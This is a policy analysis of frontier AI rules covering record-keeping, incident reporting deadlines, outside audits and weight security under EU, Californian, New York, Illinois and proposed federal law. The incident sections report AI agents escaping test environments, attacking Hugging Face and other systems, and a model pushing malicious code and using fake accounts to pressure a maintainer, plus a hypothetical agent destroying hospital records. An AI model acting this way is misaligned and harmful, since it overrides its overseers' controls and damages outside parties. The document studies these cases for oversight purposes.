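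A detailed record would also be valuable to a thief. In the example, the two questions that got past the filter show how to get past it, and the 200 questions show which laboratory problems the company considers important. The general entry should therefore contain only the numbers, and a small group should control access to the questions and transcripts. The AI Office receives unredacted reports, but companies can send them through a secure channel, and the AI Act binds officials to confidentiality. Rivals learn little from a public summary with only the detail the state laws require.

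Companies can also abuse redaction. California's SB 53 allows only redactions "necessary" to protect the interests it lists, but it has no quick procedure for challenging one. The FRONTIER Act would give officials a 30-day review of redactions in reports by licensed outside verifiers. The Commerce Department would instead get an unredacted copy of the developer's own transparency report, so officials, but not the public, could spot an unjustified redaction.

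### The four tests and the five futures

Regulators require documents drawn from the shared record, and the EU also requires much of the supporting evidence, but no regime requires companies to keep it all in one record. Even without any law, the record would reduce risk modestly. Evaluators of the next model could see why the company accepted the last one, and a manager who has to write a reason beside a score may notice that they don't have one. That benefit disappears if people fill in entries after the decision.

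Record-keeping software is cheap to change, and most of the cost is staff time. Reconstructing records for old models is expensive, so a company should start with its next model and add older ones only where a law still requires documents. Keeping records creates considerable legal exposure, but a company that makes accurate statements benefits more from good records than it risks.

| Future | Documents the company owes | Effect on the record |
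|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | EU and state documents, perhaps with more states | Saves the most work, because the most templates draw on it |
| US federal minimum | A federal model card as well as any stricter state report | One more template, in machine-readable form |
| US federal-only rule | The federal card replaces the state safety reports | Staff retire the state templates and keep the entries |
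| Government approval | An application for each release, probably close to the Code's model report | Officials would want the evidence and decisions as well as the summaries |
| Deregulation | EU documents only | Still supports the company's own decisions and its promises to customers |

California's training-data law would probably survive a federal-only rule like the July text, because it covers none of the three subjects on which the bill would override state law.

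It is too early to build a template for federal reports. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, still in committee, would let the Commerce Department set the format of the reports by regulation, so a template written now could be wrong even if the bill passed unchanged. Storing scores, dates and model versions in separate fields, instead of in paragraphs of text, takes little work now and would make any machine-readable format easier to produce.

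## Detecting and reporting safety incidents

Unlike a model report, which a developer can write when it chooses, an incident report may be due within days or hours, often before anyone knows exactly what happened. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance what counts as an incident and who sends the notice.

In ordinary safety work, an incident is an event that caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because a safeguard worked or people were lucky. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, although nothing has happened yet. For example, an unrepaired flaw in a server where a company stores model weights is a hazard. If an intruder gets in through the flaw and staff disconnect the server before any files leave, the company has had a near miss. If the intruder copies the weights, the company has had an incident, but not necessarily one that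 the law requires it to report.

### What the laws count as reportable

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. The texts from the California Legislature, the Illinois General Assembly and, for New York, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) list four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
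2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The first three require actual harm, although one injury is enough for the first and third. Only the fourth covers a near miss. The theft of a model's weights would not trigger a report in any of the three states if nobody had yet been hurt.

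The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined safety incidents more broadly. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's summary of that version, describes a safety incident as an event that gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, for example through autonomous behaviour or the failure of a safeguard. That definition would have covered many near misses. The federal FRONTIER Act would move back toward a broad definition, because three of its four triggers require no harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* points out.

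The EU's Code of Practice treats the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. Its other categories, listed with the deadlines below, include harm to a single person. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73 of the AI Act. The European Commission's draft guidance on that duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover general-purpose models. China's four-hour rule applies to damage to networks and data.

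### The deadlines and when each clock starts

| Regime | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | Department of Financial Services |
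| Illinois | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office |
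| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | As above | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | As above | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above | AI Office |

The Illinois entry follows the statute and METR rather than CSIS, which gives 15 days. The EU's deadlines come from the Code, so they bind only its signatories. The AI Act itself requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to report "without undue delay".

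Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer's AI agent escapes its controls and permanently destroys a hospital's patient records. By 3 p.m. engineers know that their model was involved. At 11 a.m. on Tuesday the hospital tells the company that the failure has injured one patient and is endangering others. At 4 p.m. on Thursday the company's lawyers formally conclude that this is a critical safety incident.

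The 24-hour notice is due by 11 a.m. on Wednesday, and the EU's first report is due the same day. The Illinois report is due by 11 a.m. on Friday, and California's by 17 March. New York's wording allows the deadline to run from either of two points. If it runs from the lawyers' conclusion, the company has until Sunday afternoon, but the facts were clear enough on Tuesday, so Friday morning is the safer deadline. A company that waited for its lawyers' conclusion would have missed the first two deadlines.

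These reporting deadlines all start from something the company knows, so a developer that never looks for incidents may never trigger one. State law partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and to follow the process they describe. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large ones.

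### Testing the definitions on the events of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

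That month, OpenAI's agents also escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that Anthropic has disclosed that its agents left test environments and hacked other systems. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential as models improve.

The table assumes that each model exceeds the compute thresholds and that all the laws were in force.

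| Event | The three state laws | First version of the RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks a software project | No | Perhaps, as evidence of dangerous autonomous behaviour | Doubtful, since no harm resulted |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI to escape | Probably | Probably, unless the research exemption applies |
| Anthropic's agents hack other systems | Only if the agents deceived Anthropic to escape | Perhaps | Depends on how serious the breaches were, and on the exemption |

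Mythos 5 deceived the project's maintainer, but the state definition covers only deception of the developer. The OpenAI case depends on the meaning of "deceptive techniques," which the statutes don't define. An agent that escapes a test environment through a hole in it has defeated a control, but it may not have deceived anyone. So California may have had no right to a report about an attack that led its attorney general to sue.

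The people affected could still have reported it. All three states provide for reports from the public, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where anyone can file one confidentially. But an outsider often can't tell that a frontier model was responsible.

### The EU's research exemption

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*) that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law's scope.

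The text of the Act supports the lawyers. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models. If OpenAI had not yet sold those models in the EU, it can argue that it had no duty under the Act to report what the agents did.

The Commission could reply that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and that Hugging Face is a real company. But the Act defines that kind of testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. The Commission could also cite the Code, whose text is copied in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code's signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development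 before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

The third reply is probably the strongest. The exemption covers a model only until its release, and the Code requires signatories to use information about serious incidents in their risk assessments. So the Commission could ask whether a company considered an escape during testing when it assessed the models it did sell. The exemption also offers little protection if the model was already on the EU market when it misbehaved.

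Timing is another difficulty, because the OpenAI attack and the British test both took place in July and the Commission could not punish breaches of these rules until 2 August. Until the Commission or a court settles these questions, a developer can send the AI Office a short notice about any escape that reaches an outsider's system, stating that the company does not concede that the Act applies.

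### A process that can absorb new deadlines

Logging takes the longest to build of any part of the process, and it has to start before any incident. According to the Code's recitals, evidence about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and the company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the event. The company needs continuous logs of what each model did, which version it was, which outside systems it contacted, and which alerts staff received. The logs should also record when each person learned each fact, because legal deadlines run from then.

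Customers are another source of information. Kilpatrick notes that companies using a model are often the first to see odd behaviour. Signatories of the Code have to tell these customers how to report incidents.

Staff then sort each event by severity, using facts that they can establish quickly. These levels and internal deadlines are one possible design:

| Level | What staff know | What the company does |
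|---|---|---|
| 1 | People are in danger now | Calls the emergency authorities at once, and in any case within 24 hours |
| 2 | Someone was harmed, a model or intruder reached a system it should not have, or a model deceived its monitors | Sends a first notice to every relevant authority within 48 hours |
| 3 | A safeguard failed, but a second one contained the problem | Investigates within two weeks and shares the lesson internally |
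| 4 | Someone has found a hazard | Assigns an owner and a date for fixing it |

The level definitions don't refer to any statute, so lawmakers can change a legal definition without forcing engineers to relearn the system. Lawyers keep a separate list of which authorities might require a report at each level. The 48-hour limit comes from the EU's shortest deadline. Applying it to all level 2 events means staff sometimes rush unnecessarily, but they don't have to spend that time arguing about which category an event belongs to.

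Someone with authority to send incident notices has to be on call, including on weekends. If an alert reveals a reportable incident at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 72-hour deadline expires at 6 p.m. on Monday. A legal team that works from 9 to 6 on weekdays would have nine working hours to meet that deadline, and none to meet a 48-hour one.

The first notice can be short. California, New York and Illinois each ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. Their reporting forms must also include a question about whether the event involved internal use of the model. Developers can amend their reports in each state as they learn more, so the first notice should separate what the company knows from what it suspects. New York's regulator may also write rules requiring information after an incident.

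The EU demands more follow-up. According to METR's summary, the Code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. If the hospital incident were resolved on 1 June 2027, the company would have to submit updates around 31 March, 28 April and 26 May, and a final report by 31 July. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

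The reports must include a root-cause analysis, which traces the incident back to the failures that made it possible. In the Hugging Face case, a shallow analysis would identify only the gap in the test environment. A better one would also explain why monitoring was off and trace that to OpenAI's underestimate of what its model could do. Changing how the company decides when to monitor could prevent escapes that repairing the gap would not.

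Companies have published little about how they detect and report safety incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no public information on a serious-incident reporting framework at OpenAI.

### What aviation and data protection can teach

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport struck a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

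The US aviation regulator responded with a voluntary reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the regulator soon had NASA receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It removes names from the reports and publishes warnings based on them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

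Flying has become far safer since then, but better aircraft, training and navigation also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting. The TWA crash is still strong evidence that a near miss at one company can provide the warning another company needs.

The evidence from data protection is statistically stronger, but the effect is smaller. American states adopted laws at different times requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data, so researchers could compare states with and without such laws. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average. Disclosure lets people protect themselves after a breach and gives companies more reason to prevent one. A report to an AI regulator works less directly,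 because the public may never see it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries. Two of the central design questions it identifies are whether reports should go to regulators or other agencies, and how to balance mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. The frontier AI laws have so far established mandatory reporting rather than voluntary channels. Their definitions leave out most near misses, and none offers protection from penalties like that pilots can get for voluntarily reporting safety problems.

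AI companies have a partial substitute. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear how they use the agreement. It also covers only members, so Hugging Face or a volunteer who maintains a software project would not have received a warning through it.

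### Too many reports, or too much evidence

Some object that short deadlines and cautious lawyers will bury officials in trivial reports. This happened after the EU's data protection law introduced its own 72-hour deadline in May 2018. Four months later, a deputy head of the UK's data protection regulator said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that their breach didn't need a report.

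Frontier AI laws are much less likely to cause such a flood because they cover few companies, and the state definition is so narrow that the 2026 events may not have met it. Ziosi and colleagues worry at least as much about too little reporting, and write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also note that the state still has to decide how to sort incident reports. A developer can help officials decide which notices to read first by marking each one with the severity level it assigned.

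The objection about legal exposure is harder to answer. Under the Code's recitals, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares these reports to data-breach notices, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

California, Illinois and New York restrict the public's access to incident reports more than prosecutors' access. All three exempt the reports from their public-records laws. California's statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, limits the state's yearly summaries, which begin in January 2027, to anonymized and aggregated information. But Illinois sends every report to its attorney general, and New York's regulator must consider passing reports to that state's attorney general. Because there are so few frontier developers,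 readers may also guess which company an anonymous summary describes.

A developer still has good reasons to report safety incidents. In California and New York, a large developer that fails to report them risks the same fines as one that breaks its own framework. Reporting also doesn't prevent a company from defending itself. According to IRMI's account of the New York law, a large developer can argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

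Root-cause analyses and near-miss logs are riskier, because they record in detail what the company did wrong and no American frontier law requires them. The company should write them anyway, because the same weakness is likely to cause a worse incident later, and a plaintiff would then ask why nobody investigated the first one.

### The four tests and the five futures

Demand for incident reporting is strong. The EU, three American states and China all require some kind of report, although they define incidents differently. Detection reduces risk even where no law requires it, because a company can't stop an escape it hasn't noticed. Monitoring software and on-call staff are expensive but useful under any rule, and changing the forms and deadlines costs almost nothing. Legal exposure is moderate and comes more from internal analyses than from short notices.

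| Future | What the developer must report | Effect on the process |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | Different events to several authorities, perhaps with more states | One first notice supplies every form, and the shortest clock sets the pace |
| US federal minimum | Federal incidents, plus whatever stricter states add | The state laws already provide for accepting equivalent federal reports, with conditions |
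| US federal-only rule | Federal incidents alone, within 72 hours under the July text | Staff retire the state forms, and more near misses become reportable |
| Government approval of releases | Probably a history of incidents with each application | The log becomes part of the evidence for a release |
| Deregulation | EU incidents only | Detection continues, and sharing lessons depends on voluntary channels |

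State provisions for accepting federal reports could matter a great deal under a federal minimum. California and New York may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows it satisfies the state's reporting duty. New York still requires a copy of each report when the developer sends it to the federal authorities. Illinois also requires the federal law to mandate comparable independent audits. A developer that breaks a designated federal rule also breaks the state law.

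Government approval of releases would discourage honest logging the most, because engineers would feel pressure to record fewer near misses if each one could delay the next release. American aviation had the same problem with pilots, who feared for their licences, and solved it by having NASA collect the reports. An AI regulator with power over releases could likewise have a separate body collect near-miss reports and share the lessons without naming the companies.

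## Outside evaluators and auditors

AI companies produce their own safety frameworks, test results and incident reports. Outsiders can check these in three roles. An outside evaluator tests a model. An auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedures. A government tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models for the state.

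In the invented example, a model answered 42 percent of 200 laboratory questions correctly, above the company's action level of 40 percent, and went on sale with a filter. An outside evaluator would write new questions and try to get past the filter, which could be done without learning who had approved the release. An auditor would check that the test took place before release, that the filter was running and that the right executive signed the decision. These checks could all pass without the auditor learning whether the 200 questions were any good.

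People use "evaluator" and "auditor" loosely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve "auditing" for work that tests companies' claims and judges their practices, with deep access to confidential information. They write that, by this definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Illinois uses "audit" for the check on procedures alone. Anyone reading a bill that requires an audit therefore has to look at what the auditor must conclude.

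### The requirement that lawmakers keep removing

Requirements for outside checks have fared worse in negotiation than most other shared requirements. Lawmakers removed them from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Those laws require a large developer only to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how much they were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that uses no third parties can probably comply by saying so.

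The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have outside evaluators test a model for systemic risk unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or unless they searched early and found nobody qualified. Illinois law requires a yearly audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act would require audits and, for the largest companies, ongoing outside assessment of safety.

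Companies have reason to resist outside evaluation because an outsider may reach a conclusion they would rather not publish. Under the other shared duties, the company writes the framework, picks the tests and drafts the report itself.

### The Illinois audit in detail

The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company whose yearly revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets these terms:

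| Subject | What the statute requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result |
| Competence | Demonstrated ability, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company published |
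| Confidentiality | The company may insist on review at its premises and limit note-taking and copying |
| Contents | Whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and a detailed assessment of internal controls |
| Disclosure about the audit | Methods, personnel, conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted copy on the company's website within 30 days |
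| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

The independence rule has gaps. The statute does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer or also sells it advice. Nothing requires a company to change auditors periodically. State officials may also see only part of the auditor's report, because the company sends them the redacted copy and can keep the redactions in place if they ask for access.

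The auditor mainly checks whether the company complied with the section of the law on frameworks and reports. If a company's framework promises only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor has little to hold it to, even if an agent escapes. If the framework relies on a weak test for biological risk, the auditor only confirms that the company ran it. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on LessWrong, compares this to a detective who checks only that a suspect's alibi is consistent. The post's proposed remedy includes independently repeating the developer's capability tests and attacking its safeguards.

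That criticism is right about the audit's purpose but slightly underestimates what it can cover. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance has grounds to compare public claims with the company's records. If the company in the laboratory example had publicly denied that its model had any unusual ability, a competent auditor should report the denial as a deviation, without needing to run any tests.

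### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July bill separates two jobs that Illinois covers with one word. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, every large developer would undergo a yearly compliance audit. "Very large" developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to assess continuously whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

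The federal size tests differ from those in Illinois. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A startup that trains a frontier model, earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

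Under the bill, the federal verifier would judge safeguards acceptable if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, $20 billion of expected benefits would offset a 2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which few members of the public would accept. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write licensing rules, and those rules may tighten the standard. The June draft had assigned licensing to CAISI, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, so developers have little reason yet to plan around any particular licensing office.

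### California trusts first and verifies later

Under SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, companies disclose evidence about practices they designed themselves, and public bodies check it. In their November 2026 study of how to carry out the law, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its ecosystem for evaluation and assessment.

That need is large because SB 53 includes few checks on companies. California receives incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and whistleblower complaints, but the law does not provide for anyone to test a model or inspect a company's records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first outlined the law's approach, had already warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", a line quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The report gave the example of tobacco companies that distorted what the public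 knew.

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that begin to set up a system of outside AI auditors in California. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating independent verification organisations (CalMatters, 2026). AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or verification organisation, but MLex (2026) describes the two laws as the infrastructure for later audit requirements.

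Under an early draft of SB 813, courts hearing injury claims would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. Lawmakers dropped that clause, and the Illinois statute offers no such protection either. A developer that passes an audit may still find the report useful in court.

On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that go much further, including mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California, which struck audits from SB 53, could have a stricter rule than Illinois within two years.

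### What outside testing has found

Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British and American government institutes before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its open model gpt-oss, and the two companies tested each other's systems. The British institute's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 uncovered behaviour that is very important for deciding how to contain such a model, but the test also exposed a stranger's software project to attack.

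These findings come from a small group of evaluators with unusual access. As of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. A few collaborations with government institutes included access to a model's written reasoning or to internal documents, and hardly anyone could examine a model's internal workings. Companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back.

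Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts drawn up for each evaluation, and companies do not always name them. Outsiders can rarely learn how many days a tester had, so they can't compare that time with the 20 business days the Code suggests for most evaluations. They also can't tell whether a company softened or withheld an unwelcome result. The published cases therefore show that outside testing can find real problems, but not how often it does.

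Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how much a given audit proves:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properties of a particular system, relying largely on information from the company | The best current practice, and their baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the whole company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
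| 3 | More of the same, with fewer things taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The Illinois audit does not fit neatly into any level of this scale. The auditor sees confidential records and examines the whole company's controls, as at level 2, but does not have to test a model.

### Objections, and what accounting can teach

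Too few people can do this work. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on the same day as California's deadline for its verification organisations, and the federal bill would add to the demand. But there are few companies to audit, and the laws allow auditors to pool expertise. An Illinois auditor can contract specialists, and federal verifiers could subcontract parts of an assessment. The Code's exception for companies that find nobody qualified is a worse solution because it rewards them for not searching hard.

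Conflicts of interest are the more serious worry, and they have long been a problem in financial auditing. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the company and about $27 million for other services to it. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. AI evaluators fit that description better than Andersen did, since Enron provided well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. If a firm that large could go easy on one client, a small nonprofit that needs a developer's goodwill for access is in an even weaker position.

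The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required lead audit partners to rotate and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Illinois has adopted none of these measures. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar inspector for AI auditors, along with standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. Many of them work for organisations that could sell such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so their argument that the audits are needed deserves some skepticism, though their remedies would also constrain those organisations.

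The field is small enough that moves between research groups, AI companies and government are hard to avoid. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie study, one writer now works at Anthropic, an adviser works at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Publishing a list of evaluators' financial ties and past employers is an easy first step.

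Companies worry about leaks because an audit file describes their weaknesses in one place. Illinois lets them keep the file on their own premises, and they already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. But an auditor who cannot copy documents may struggle to defend a conclusion a year later, so the company should preserve exactly what the auditor saw.

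The hardest objection to answer is that a clean report will make people feel safer than they are. Accountants call this the expectations gap. The public thinks an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise far less. Suppose a company promises to monitor all 3,000 tests it runs in a year but fails to monitor 60. An auditor who checks 50 tests at random has a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of finding no failure. With 150 tests the chance falls to 5 percent. A report narrows the gap if it states the sample size, the level of assurance, and the changes that would make it out of date. But most people will read only the headline, and they can easily mistake "substantially complied" for "safe".

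### What a developer can prepare in 2027

Most of the preparation is the same whichever law prevails.

| | Outside evaluator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| What they need | The model with the fewest safeguards, plus the tools and computing budget that users get | The framework, unredacted reports, dated decisions, logs and staff to interview |
| Where they work | A secure account or the company's machines | The company's premises, with agreed limits on copying |
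| What they may publish | Their findings, once the company has removed dangerous details | Their report, with a reason for each redaction |
| How the company pays | A fixed fee, whatever the result | A fixed fee, with any other paid work disclosed |

The tools matter because a model tested without them may look harmless. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI stressed in its May 2026 guidance on outside evaluations that what a model can do depends on the tools, memory and budget it is given. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and has a stake in the subject.

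Both contracts should let the company correct factual errors but not change conclusions. It also helps to define the auditor's task as "compliance with the company's framework and any applicable audit law" instead of naming SB 315, and to include a right to end the contract if the audit is no longer legally required.

An auditor needs records that someone outside the company can follow. The sampling example works only if the company can produce a complete list of its 3,000 tests, generated automatically so that nobody can leave out those with unfavorable results. A trial audit of one model release in 2027 would show whether such lists exist. It would also create a written record of any failures, and California and New York can already fine a company for violating its own framework, so managers should commission the audit only if they intend to fix the problems it finds.

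A large developer would gain little by waiting for Congress to settle the matter. If the July bill became law on 1 March 2027, its audits would start in March 2028, two months after those in Illinois, so the developer would need an auditor that year either way.

### The four tests and the five futures

Legal requirements for outside evaluations and audits are weaker than those for frameworks or incident reports. Only Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, and only signatories of the Code must use outside evaluators, though California and Congress are both moving towards more requirements. Even if no law required either practice, outside testing would reduce risk more clearly than a compliance audit, because testers have found flaws that companies then fixed. Companies can reuse access systems and good records when the rules change, but not a long contract tied to one state's format. Audits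 carry high legal risk because the company must publish its own deviations and send them to the attorney general, who can sue over them.

| Future | What outsiders must check | Effect on preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | Compliance in Illinois, models under the Code, perhaps both in California | One auditor and one evaluator can serve several regimes, with different reports |
| US federal minimum | Federal compliance, and safety at the largest companies, with stricter state rules on top | Illinois may accept a federal audit that is at least as strict as its own |
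| US federal-only rule | As above, without the states | The company changes the report's format and keeps the auditor |
| Government approval of releases | Probably every new frontier model, before release | Secure access for testers becomes urgent, because each delay holds up a product |
| Deregulation | Models covered by the Code | The audit contract can lapse, and outside testing stays worth paying for |

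A developer with a limited budget should therefore put outside testing first. It can give a competent evaluator access to its next model now, with enough time to test it and the right to publish the results, and then hire an auditor on one-year contracts starting in late 2027.

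## Weight security, internal oversight and whistleblower protection

An auditor visits once a year, and an outside evaluator may have a model for only a few weeks. The rest of the time, a developer relies on its own people to protect the model from theft, hold back a dangerous release, and speak up when a manager ignores a problem. Companies have resisted rules on weight security, internal oversight and whistleblower protection less than rules on outside audits.

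### What a thief would get

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model.

Theft also removes most of the developer's safeguards. In the earlier invented example, a company sold a model with a filter, run on the company's servers, that blocked dangerous laboratory questions. A thief could run the model without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the company would have no account to block and no way to recall the copy.

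The size of a model's weight file gives defenders some time. Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights stored at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes, and the company limits data leaving the servers that hold them to 1 megabyte per second. Copying the file at that rate would take about 23 days, and if the security team noticed within a day, the thief would have at most about 4 percent of it. But a thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only about six days, and an employee with physical access might not need the connection at all.

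### A minimum in the EU, a description in the states

Signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must write a "security goal" that names the attackers their defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a government, and any other attackers the company expects, which could include a foreign intelligence service.

The Code lists measures including limits on how fast data can leave, an inventory of every device that stores the weights, encryption, and a review at least every six months of which people and software have access. It also lists protections against insiders: background checks, integrity tests of staff, and isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same objective and it justifies the change to the AI Office.

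SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, sets no minimum for weight security. Weight security is one of the ten topics that a large developer's framework must describe, so a developer that promised only to require strong passwords could comply by requiring them. New York will have the same rule from January 2027, and Illinois from 2028.

The Code refers companies to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND that defines five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably stop.

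| RAND level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations |

The Code's minimum goal is closest to level 3, although having that goal does not prove that the defences meet it. SB 53 does not correspond to any level.

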